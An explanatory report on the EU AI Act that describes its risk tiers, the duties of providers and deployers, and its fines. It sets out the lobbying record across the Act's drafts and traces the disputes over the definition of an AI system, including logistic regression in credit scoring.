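# Industry lobbying and the definitions of prohibited and high-risk AI in European law

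## The AI Act and the drafts it passed through

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. The EU opted for binding rules, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, while most regulators elsewhere have issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. A company based outside the EU also falls under the Act if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people there use what its system produces. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, as well as systems built solely for scientific research, according to the scope article in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the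 current text.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for and regulates each class differently, from a complete ban to almost no duties. A system's class depends on the Act's definitions, so companies, trade associations, governments and campaign groups spent years arguing over individual words in them.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety, the model for EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, the manufacturer checks its own product against legal requirements, puts a "CE" mark on it, and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. The AI Act applies the same method to software that ranks job applicants or assesses asylum claims, and uses it to protect fundamental rights as well as physical safety.

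### The four levels and the separate rules for models

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that Article 5 bans, apart from exceptions set out in the article. Testing or documenting a system does not exempt a company from a ban. The Commission counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026.

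High-risk systems are legal, on conditions. A system gets this label by one of two routes. The first runs through product law: the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety rules already cover and for which those rules require an outside assessment. Software that helps to steer a surgical robot is the Commission's example. The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

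- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

The next level down consists of transparency duties, now in Article 50. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Users of emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. These duties can overlap with those of the level above. A chatbot that interviews job candidates, for example, can be high-risk and also subject to the duty to make clear that it is a machine.

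Everything else is minimal risk and almost unregulated by the Act. The law firm CMS gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples and describes them as free of any regulatory intervention, but every provider and deployer of an AI system must still take steps to support its staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 amendment clarified that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of it.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many distinct tasks and go into many different products. An AI system is the finished product built around a model. Since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025), developers of general-purpose models have had duties regardless of how the models are used. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt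 a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, work to reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or tampering. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance.

### How a label becomes a list of duties

The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include CV-sorting software for recruitment, so the label presumably applies to a program that a software company sells to employers to rank job applications.

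The Act divides the duties between a provider and a deployer. The software company is the provider, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the party that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its own work. The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user", which is misleading because the term never meant the job applicant. The provider has nearly all the demanding duties.

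Before the first sale, the company must set up a continuous process for finding and reducing risks, and show that its training data are relevant and representative. It must also write technical documentation and make the program record logs automatically, according to *Obligations on providers* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. It must design the program so that a person can oversee it and so that it reaches an appropriate level of accuracy. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* also lists a quality management system, a conformity assessment, a signed declaration, the CE mark and an entry in a public EU database.

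Conformity assessment checks whether a system meets these requirements, and the company that provides a CV sorter carries it out itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three-part procedure. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

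The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that the same self-assessment applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The eighth is biometrics, where a system may need assessment by a notified body, an independent certification firm approved by a member state. Providers of biometric systems may still assess themselves if they have fully applied official technical standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

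So the high-risk rules are much lighter than the licensing of medicines, where a public authority examines the product before anyone may sell it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed this in the 2021 draft, which described notified bodies at length but gave them almost nothing to do. They also argued that the real rule-making would happen in two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, and few companies would rather interpret the legal text themselves. In 2021 the Commission expected those standards in 2024 or 2025. They came late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which will apply to our CV sorter from 2 December 2027.

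The employer's share is smaller but more visible to the people affected. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them
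- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them

A deployer that has reason to think an AI program presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and not on the underlying technology. The high-risk duties that apply to a text-ranking program sold for ranking job candidates would not apply if the same program were sold to a warehouse for sorting invoices. An employer that turns a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking candidates becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier then has to hand over documentation and offer technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out converting its product to a high-risk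 use.

The duties also do not apply to a system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A CV sorter first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay on sale, unchanged, without its provider doing any of the work described above.

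### Fines

The Act sets three ceilings on fines, which the software consultancy INNOQ summarises in *Article 99*. Each ceiling combines a fixed sum with a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher of the two amounts applies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
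| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion can therefore be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice and up to €300 million for breaching the high-risk rules. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €350,000 for a banned practice. The 2026 amendment extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, "small mid-caps", for the second and third rows but not the first. Providers of general-purpose models answer directly to the Commission, which can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

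These fines are maximums, and an authority may impose far less. It can also order a product off the market, which could hurt a firm with only one product more than the fine. Even so, the possible penalties and duties are enough to explain the lobbying. If a company gets a duty softened, it still has to comply with what remains. If it gets the definition changed to exclude its product, the documentation, assessment, database entry and exposure to fines no longer apply to it or to any competitor selling the same kind of system.

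### Who writes the text

Three institutions make EU law. Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal. Both must adopt the same text before it becomes law.

The Commission usually begins with a policy paper and a public consultation, then drafts the proposal internally, and outsiders see those drafts only if they leak. In the Council, national officials work through the proposal article by article, while the government holding the six-month rotating presidency circulates compromise texts, leading to a negotiating position called a "general approach". Slovenia, France and Czechia held the presidency in turn during this work on the AI Act. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least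 65% of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a text, so persuading the governments of a few large countries can be enough to stop a provision. In Parliament, committees prepare amendments and the full house votes on its position.

Parliament and the Council reconcile their conflicting texts in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between small teams from each institution, with the Commission present as broker and technical adviser. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius fairly call it an "informal back-room compromise". The negotiators work from a document with four parallel columns: the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version, and the agreed wording, which starts empty. Officials settle the easy lines between meetings, and politicians bargain over the hard ones, often in a last session that runs through the night. They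 may concede on one article in return for a gain on an unrelated one. Both institutions then vote on the deal, normally without reopening it.

Negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to the chronology of European Sources Online, a database of EU documents.

### The seven texts

Each step produced at least one document, and comparing them shows when a phrase was added to or removed from the law. The dates for the last row come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

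| Date | Text | Issued by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | White Paper on Artificial Intelligence | Commission | Policy options for public consultation, with no draft articles |
| January 2021 | Leaked draft regulation | Commission | Internal draft; the press published it in April 2021 |
| 21 April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act | Commission | Formal start of the legislative procedure |
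| 6 December 2022 | General approach | Council | Negotiating position of the governments |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Parliament | Negotiating position of the elected chamber |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Parliament and Council | Law, in force since 1 August 2024 |
| 8 July 2026 | AI Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Parliament and Council | Law, in force since 27 July 2026 |

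Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the leaked draft of January 2021 required providers to specify measures that would let the person overseeing a high-risk system decline to use its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences", and required users to follow those measures. The official proposal in April instead stressed the user's discretion in organising its own resources, and mentioned overseers' need for competence, training and authority only in the recitals, the explanatory preamble that does not bind by itself. The 2024 Act moved competence, training and authority into a binding article, which also keeps the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources but does not restore the protection from negative consequences. The changes between January and April 2021 came before Parliament or the Council had a text to amend, so any outsider who influenced them must have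 done so through the Commission.

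## What the lobbying record shows and how influence is judged

Lobbying on the AI Act left four main kinds of record: registers of meetings, documents that public bodies released on request, submissions to public consultations, and leaked papers. None of these was designed to show who suggested a particular phrase in a law. The record is thinnest for the Council, where a few large governments can block a text.

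### Records and their gaps

The Commission publishes records of its most senior people's meetings with lobbyists. Meetings with the managers below them were added to the public data only in 2025, according to *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025), an article on Integrity Watch, the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU's lobbying database. In 2020, when officials were working on the first drafts of the AI Act, a lobbyist could presumably meet the manager in charge without the meeting appearing in that data.

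Parliament's register had bigger gaps. Until November 2023, according to Transparency International EU's *Green Deal imbalance unveiled*, the only members who had to publish their meetings were committee chairs, the rapporteur who steers a law through Parliament, and the shadow rapporteurs who follow it for the other political groups. By that date Parliament had already adopted its position on the AI Act, and the final deal was weeks away. Reporting was voluntary for other members, and assistants did not have to report. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a study of lobbying on the Act, reports one assistant's remark that successful lobbyists prefer to see assistants, because assistants do the drafting. Some members who had to report did so only after Schyns contacted them, and nobody in the Identity and Democracy group reported any meetings on AI.

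All members and their assistants must now declare their lobby meetings. Transparency International EU (2025) counted over 30,000 since the current term began, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term, and attributes the increase largely to the new rule. If that is right, the old register probably missed more than half of the meetings that took place while Parliament was debating the AI Act. The new register also has gaps. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* reports that 88 members had declared no meetings a year into the term.

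There are almost no records of lobbying in the Council. National diplomats in Brussels have no duty to declare meetings with lobbyists, and many member states have no lobbying register at home. An EU official told Schyns that such contacts are entirely each country's responsibility. These contacts did take place. According to the minutes of an October 2021 meeting, Facebook told a commissioner's staff that it was in touch with member states about the Act.

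Those minutes became public because EU law gives people a right to request documents from the institutions. Verheecke, *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, for example, asks the Commission for every email, agenda and note connected with a March 2024 meeting with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Individual members of Parliament do not have to answer such requests. For the Council, researchers instead asked the Swedish government for the papers that companies had sent to it, so much of the written evidence on lobbying of governments comes from just one of the 27 member states.

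Released documents can also mislead. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva, Vranken and Bank, accused participants in workshops on another digital law of hiding their ties to large companies. It later needed a correction because the Commission had left most participants' affiliations out of the files it released, and many of those people had disclosed them.

Consultation submissions are the most orderly source because they are dated and name their senders, but they contain only what an organisation is willing to say in public. Leaked papers can be franker. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a research centre that studies multinational companies, cites a Google memo from the fight over earlier digital laws that set out a plan to "reset the political narrative". Testimony supplies some dates. *Compte rendu n° 45* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) records a French parliamentary committee's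 questioning of Cédric O in May 2026, at which the chair went through his career: secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, co-founder and shareholder of Mistral from April 2023, and its public affairs adviser until February 2024.

### Counting meetings

The figures that journalists and academics quote most often come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which published Schyns's study. It describes itself as a research and campaign group that challenges corporate influence on EU policy, so it has a stake in the result. It also explains how it counted, so others can check its work. Its later counts are in *Byte by byte*, published in late 2023, before negotiators reached their deal.

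| Who held the meetings | Period | Meetings on AI | With industry and trade associations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament | 2019 to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 | 56% |
| Members of Parliament | January to 12 October 2023 | 277 | 185 | 67% |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, before the December deal | 97 | 84 | 87% |

For the Parliament counts, the transparency project Parltrack collected every published meeting. The researchers kept those whose title or related file mentioned artificial intelligence in any language and, for the first count, also those that mentioned Parliament's temporary committee on AI. They then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. This method misses discussions of the Act that members logged under "digital policy", and it includes meetings about AI that had nothing to do with the Act. Members also enter the same organisation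 under different names, a problem that Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* describes from its own work. Readers can check the observatory's counts by repeating them with the open dataset of published meetings since 2019 in Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe*.

The first count covers meetings with 551 lobbyists. Google had the most meetings, with 28. The consumer federation BEUC was second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14, and the campaign network European Digital Rights had 11. The best-connected civil society groups could evidently get appointments. Industry led because more companies and associations asked for them.

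Companies and business associations made up 47% of all organisations in the EU's lobbying register in 2026, and NGOs 27%, according to Transparency International EU. Industry's 56% share of Parliament's reported meetings before 2023 was somewhat above its share of the register, and its share of the Commission's meetings in 2023 was far above it. Voluntary reporting may have overstated civil society's share of the Parliament meetings. The Greens and the Left reported nearly half of all civil society meetings but only 13% of those with industry, and in the current Parliament every Green member publishes meetings. If the Greens were equally diligent before, while members who mostly met companies were not, industry's true share was higher than 56%.

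The Commission figure also needs correction, because sources give different shares of meetings held with industry. Of the 97 meetings, 84 (86.6%) were with industry, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) gives the share as 86% for "this year". In March 2024, however, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the share for 2023 at 78%, without a count or an explanation. Most likely, the earlier figure covers only part of the year and the later one covers all of it. That would require about 11 further meetings with no company or trade association present, or about 30 if half were with industry. This is possible, but late entries or a reclassification of some lobbyists could also explain the drop. The figure of 84 out of 97 is better to quote because it includes the counts. A joint press release from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups refers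 to "78% of senior Commission officials meeting with industry", which is presumably a slip, since the original figure was a share of meetings.

*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a *Financial Times* comparison of the lobbying register with published meetings. The newspaper found that Google had held 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 elections, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company. These meetings covered all subjects and took place after Parliament had approved the AI Act, so they are relevant to the Digital Omnibus and not to the Act's original text.

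### Spending, and what the companies reply

Digital companies and their associations declared lobbying budgets of €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports these totals, which Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl calculated from the EU register. The 2025 total covers 733 organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025). Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) reports that Meta declared the most, €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple with €7 million each.

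These budgets cover every digital law the organisations lobbied on, including two large ones on online platforms, and give no separate amount for the AI Act. Most of the Act's negotiation took place between the first two totals, when spending rose by 16%, and the larger increase came afterwards. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure of €73 million for the tech sector, but it counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier totals.

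Companies have said little about the AI Act counts. Google and Meta did not answer Schyns's questions, and Microsoft replied that it was "unable to accommodate" the request. More replies came in 2026, when Corporate Europe Observatory published reports on the Digital Omnibus and on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. Apple, Snap, TikTok and six industry groups rejected its claims about the consumer law, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, while Google and Meta again did not respond.

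Some groups funded by large technology companies deny that funders decide their views. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google and Amazon, told SOMO that sponsors do not influence its positions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the suggestion "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and pointed out that it has criticised its funders. Outsiders cannot tell from a register whether funders shape these groups' positions, so treating the requests of a trade association and its largest member as independent may count one request twice.

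### Meta's four-column table

The most detailed request in the Swedish files is a 134-page document that Meta sent to member states during the trilogue. It copies the format of the negotiators' four-column table, but Meta filled the last column, meant for the agreed wording, with "Meta's suggestion" and its reasons for dozens of articles and sub-articles. An official who liked a suggestion could have pasted it into the working document.

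Such a table is much more useful to a researcher than entries in a meeting register, which give only a date and a topic. It gives exact wording that anyone can compare with the final Act, and it includes the requests that failed. Critics of lobbying seldom list a company's failures, but without them nobody can judge whether a handful of successes is impressive. A company that asks for changes to dozens of provisions will get some of them by luck, or because a government already wanted the same thing. The document shows what Meta sent, but not whether anyone in the negotiations used it.

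### What academic studies found

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines what organisations wanted before there was a draft law. The Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper drew 1,216 responses. The study excluded anonymous responses and those from private citizens and organisations outside the EU, leaving 505: 201 from companies and business associations, 109 from NGOs, 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others such as trade unions and public authorities. Respondents had rated a list of concerns about AI and a list of possible legal requirements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The study averaged six answers from each list.

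| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, and the gap was widest in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. Businesses still rated binding requirements as important. Tallberg and colleagues caution against generalising beyond the organisations that took part. They also group start-ups with the largest technology firms.

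The study is also of limited use in a dispute about definitions because its questions do not address which systems the requirements should cover. The six requirements concern training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability. A company could give human oversight the full five points and still argue that its own product was not high-risk.

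Two student theses go beyond preferences. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, a master's thesis at Lund University, used computer analysis of texts to estimate which groups shaped the Act through the public consultation. Civil society, the smaller coalition, did better than expected. This result is a useful addition to the meeting counts, because a group with few meetings may still get what it asks for. But Loehr finished in 2022, before the Council and Parliament had adopted their positions, so the result does not cover the later bargaining. Similarity between texts is also not enough to show influence, because the Commission had already committed itself to "trustworthy" AI, and some of the campaigners' language would have appeared in the proposal without their submissions.

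*Who has access?* (Kappert, 2023), a University of Twente thesis, examines why some groups get meetings with the Commission and Parliament and others do not. It uses regressions on register data to test standard explanations from lobbying research, and confirms none of them. Kappert considers the small sample too limited to generalise from, so the results are weak evidence either way and do not show that resources are irrelevant to access.

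### Grading the evidence in each case

Political scientists often measure success by "preference attainment", or how close the final law is to what an actor wanted. Suppose a company wants a rule at 1 on a five-point scale of strictness, an NGO wants it at 5, and the law ends up at 2. The company is one point from its goal and the NGO is three points away, so the company did better. But a second company that also wanted 1 and did no lobbying would get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show whether lobbying affected the law.

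The AI Act illustrates this difficulty. Kira, a German non-profit concerned with AI risks, states in the German parliament's lobby register that it pressed for binding transparency and evaluation duties on providers of general-purpose AI, and that the deal of December 2023 contains such duties. Corporate Europe Observatory described the same deal as a major victory for the large technology companies, because negotiators had dropped most of what Parliament wanted. Both accounts match parts of the deal, because a compromise nearly always gives each side something. Anyone who starts out suspecting a particular lobby will therefore find passages that fit.

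Policy plans can also shape what lobbyists ask for. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft circulated a position paper responding to a plan for tiers of AI models, four days before the press reported the plan. The observatory reasonably takes this as a sign that the company had inside information. It is poor evidence that Microsoft had suggested the tiers, since a well-informed lobbyist will ask for what is already planned.

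The cases in the following sections are therefore graded on three steps, and the same steps apply to companies, governments and campaign groups:

- Match only: the outcome corresponds to what an actor asked for, and nothing else connects the two.
- Match with timing or access: the change also came soon after the request, or the actor had unusual access to the people who made it.
- Paper trail: the wording, or the minutes of a meeting, lead back to a particular submission.

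Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the Digital Omnibus with lobbying positions article by article. Each item in their comparison belongs on the lowest step unless other evidence supports it. Representatives of Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Cases like this fit the middle step if the government's position then moved towards the company's. Schyns mentions that Google's representative in the Commission's expert group on AI reportedly proposed copying a phrase from the company's own ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations. That case would reach the top step if the phrase had then appeared in the recommendations.

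Even a complete trail leaves open whether the legislators would have made the change anyway. They may have borrowed a company's sentence because it was the clearest statement of something they had already decided. The steps also don't measure how much influence an actor had. A minister who takes up a company's request after a phone call and repeats it in the Council leaves researchers very little evidence. Lobbying through governments therefore tends to get a lower grade than a paper sent to the Commission, even where it achieved more.

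## The definition of an AI system

The first test in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is whether a program is an AI system. A program that fails cannot be high-risk, even if a bank uses it to refuse loans. The bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50 also depend on the definition, so narrowing it reduces the scope of every part of the Act that deals with AI systems.

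### Four wordings

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI mainly by technique. An AI system was software built with at least one method listed in Annex I, which had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply specialists' rules to a case; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Later texts dropped the annex.

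| Text | What it covers | Condition on method | Autonomy and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "software" that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives" | At least one technique from Annex I | None |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | "a system" that produces outputs | It "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives", using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both | "elements of autonomy" |
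| Parliament's position, June 2023 | "a machine-based system" that generates outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives" | None | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), June 2024 | "a machine-based system" with "explicit or implicit objectives" | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "varying levels of autonomy"; it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

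The last group in the 2021 annex covered a great deal of ordinary software. Route planners use search methods, and a spreadsheet can fit a trend line through sales figures.

The Council began narrowing the definition. Slovenia's presidency introduced the word "infers" in November 2021, and Czechia's presidency removed the annex in 2022. A recital in the general approach also excluded systems that only execute rules written by people. But another recital gave logistic regression, a statistical method that banks use for credit scoring, as an example of machine learning, so the narrower definition still covered the banks' systems.

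Parliament's article mentioned neither inference nor any technique, though a recital distinguished AI from simpler software by its ability to learn, reason or model. For the final text, the negotiators copied, nearly word for word, most of the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States and most EU countries. The OECD had revised that definition in November 2023, a month before the trilogue ended.

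### Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

The autonomy condition excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if a person types in the data and the system then produces an output that nobody specified exactly.

Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use, so the same input may later give a different result. Because the Act uses the word "may", a system does not need this ability, and a model that its developer trained once and then froze is still an AI system. Article 3(1) therefore does not support the argument, made in many of the lobbying submissions described below, that a method which never changes after deployment cannot be AI.

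That leaves inference to separate AI from other software. Recital 12 of the Act describes inference both as the process of obtaining outputs and as the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. Under the first description alone, almost any program infers. The second concerns how developers built the system, and it covers machine learning, where a computer works out the relationship between inputs and outputs from examples. The recital also covers systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, but it excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

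The last two categories are hard to keep apart, because the rules in an expert system also come from people. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, since they combine encoded knowledge to draw a conclusion about a new patient. A payroll program that deducts a fixed percentage from each salary presumably only executes a rule. A lot of software falls between these two examples, checking dozens of conditions before it recommends something. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act*, a paper on behalf of banks and insurers, listed expert systems that assess health insurance cases as an example of what is not AI.

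### Who wanted a narrower definition

Most business requests from the legislative phase mention the OECD. AmCham EU, which lobbies for American companies in Brussels, asked in its *AI Act updated position* (2022) for a "clear and unambiguous definition" in line with the OECD's. BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, welcomed the Council's wording as a step towards the OECD definition and urged governments to defend it in the trilogue. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*, the fourteen organisations wanted Parliament to choose a definition that "does not include non-AI tools", a circular request because the dispute was over which tools are AI.

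The United States government was more specific in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an October response to the Czech drafts of September. It objected that the definition still included systems "not sophisticated enough to merit special attention under AI-focused legislation", and named "hand-crafted rules-based systems". "To avoid over-inclusiveness", it recommended something like the definition that American federal agencies use. That definition is a list of alternatives, one of which is any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Deciding who is likely to repay a loan is arguably a cognitive task, so the American text would probably not have been narrower in every respect.

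The US government sent the paper to selected officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission. In it, the US also sought lighter duties for suppliers of general-purpose AI. EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that the paper repeated much of what the US had told EU lawmakers in March. Slovenia had already introduced "infers" before the March feedback. The Council's recital on rules written by people matches the American complaint about hand-crafted systems, but the Council kept expert systems within the definition and did not adopt the US federal definition.

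Banks sought a narrower change. In January 2024, between the political deal and the final vote, seven associations of banks, credit bureaus, fintech firms and leasing companies published a joint statement, EBF's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024). It proposed rewriting a recital from Parliament's position, which said that simpler techniques such as decision trees may also need regulation, "in particular when they are used in combination with machine learning". The associations added linear and logistic regression to the list of techniques and replaced "in particular" with "only", which would have exempted these techniques whenever a bank used them without machine learning. The final Act contains neither version.

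Schyns presents the narrower definition as a result of lobbying by large technology companies. These companies had an interest in a narrower definition, but its adoption is poor evidence that their lobbying succeeded, because their best-known products are built on machine learning, which every version covers. Firms with older statistical or rule-based software in high-risk uses, often banks and insurers, had the most to gain from the disputed wording.

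Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, objected that a narrow definition invites litigation. A company can contest each condition in the definition before a regulator can discuss the harm the company's product may have caused. With a broad definition, the argument moves quickly to the system's purpose, which is easier to establish than whether its internal workings amount to inference.

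Opponents of a broad definition argue that it puts trivial software under rules written for something else. AFME, the lobby for large banks in financial markets, gives an example in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems discuss a calculator that works out a student's grade as a weighted average, and appear to exempt it through Article 6(3). The calculator would need an exemption only if it were an AI system, and, as AFME notes, a weighted average "infers nothing, learns nothing".

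Such over-breadth adds little burden overall, because most AI systems fall into the Act's minimal-risk class, which is almost unregulated. A trend line in a sales spreadsheet could count as an AI system, but its owner would have almost no new obligations. The broad definition imposes substantial obligations only where simple software serves a use listed in Annex III, such as grading students or scoring borrowers. Mistakes in these uses matter to the people affected even when the software is simple, so on balance Bryson's argument is more convincing.

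### The 2025 guidelines

The Act required the Commission to explain the definition in guidelines, which gave the banks a second chance to influence it. The questionnaire for the Commission's consultation at the end of 2024, preserved in AFME's response (2024), mentioned the banks' problem, noting that statistical methods "such as logistic regression" had raised questions about which software falls outside the Act.

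Financial firms and other data users gave similar answers. The Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, wanted the definition to focus on adaptive and autonomous systems and to exclude statistical methods with decades of safe use (IIF, 2024). In its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), FEDMA, which represents the data and marketing industry, contrasted AI that learns with "static, deterministic, hard-coded rules". The campaign group CAIDP Europe also accepted a distinction between AI and simple software, but wanted the Commission to base it on whether a system affects safety or rights. The think tank CEPS, which analysed the responses for the AI Office, found that industry organisations, AI providers and deployers made up over 47.2% of respondents and ordinary citizens 5.74% (CEPS, 2025).

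The Commission approved the guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They describe four kinds of system outside the definition:

- **Systems that improve mathematical optimisation.** One example is a machine learning model that speeds up part of an established weather simulation. Another allocates bandwidth on a satellite.
- **Basic data processing.** This covers database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and dashboards that display sales without recommending anything.
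- **Classical heuristics.** A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula is the Commission's example.
- **Simple prediction.** Such a system might forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or a shop's daily demand from its mean sales.

Some of these examples are hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The chess program works by search, but a few pages earlier the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI. The weather model is machine learning by the Commission's own description. The Commission excludes it because it only makes an existing calculation faster. That is a sensible reason, but Article 3(1) has no such condition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, says the examples "appear to lack an obvious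 underlying logic".

Paragraph 42, which covers optimisation, excludes from the definition systems used to improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission concedes that such models can infer, but considers that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats long use of a method as a sign of this.

### Logistic regression in credit scoring

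Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event with two possible outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults. It first adds up the facts about an applicant, each multiplied by a weight, and then converts the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank uses z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 2.5 × (share of income spent on debt) − 0.1 × (years in the current job). An applicant with two missed payments, 40% of income spent on debt and five years in the job has z = −0.9, or a default probability of about 29%. Without the missed payments, z falls to −2.5 and the probability to about 8%. If the bank refuses everyone above 20%, it refuses this applicant but would have approved the loan without the missed payments.

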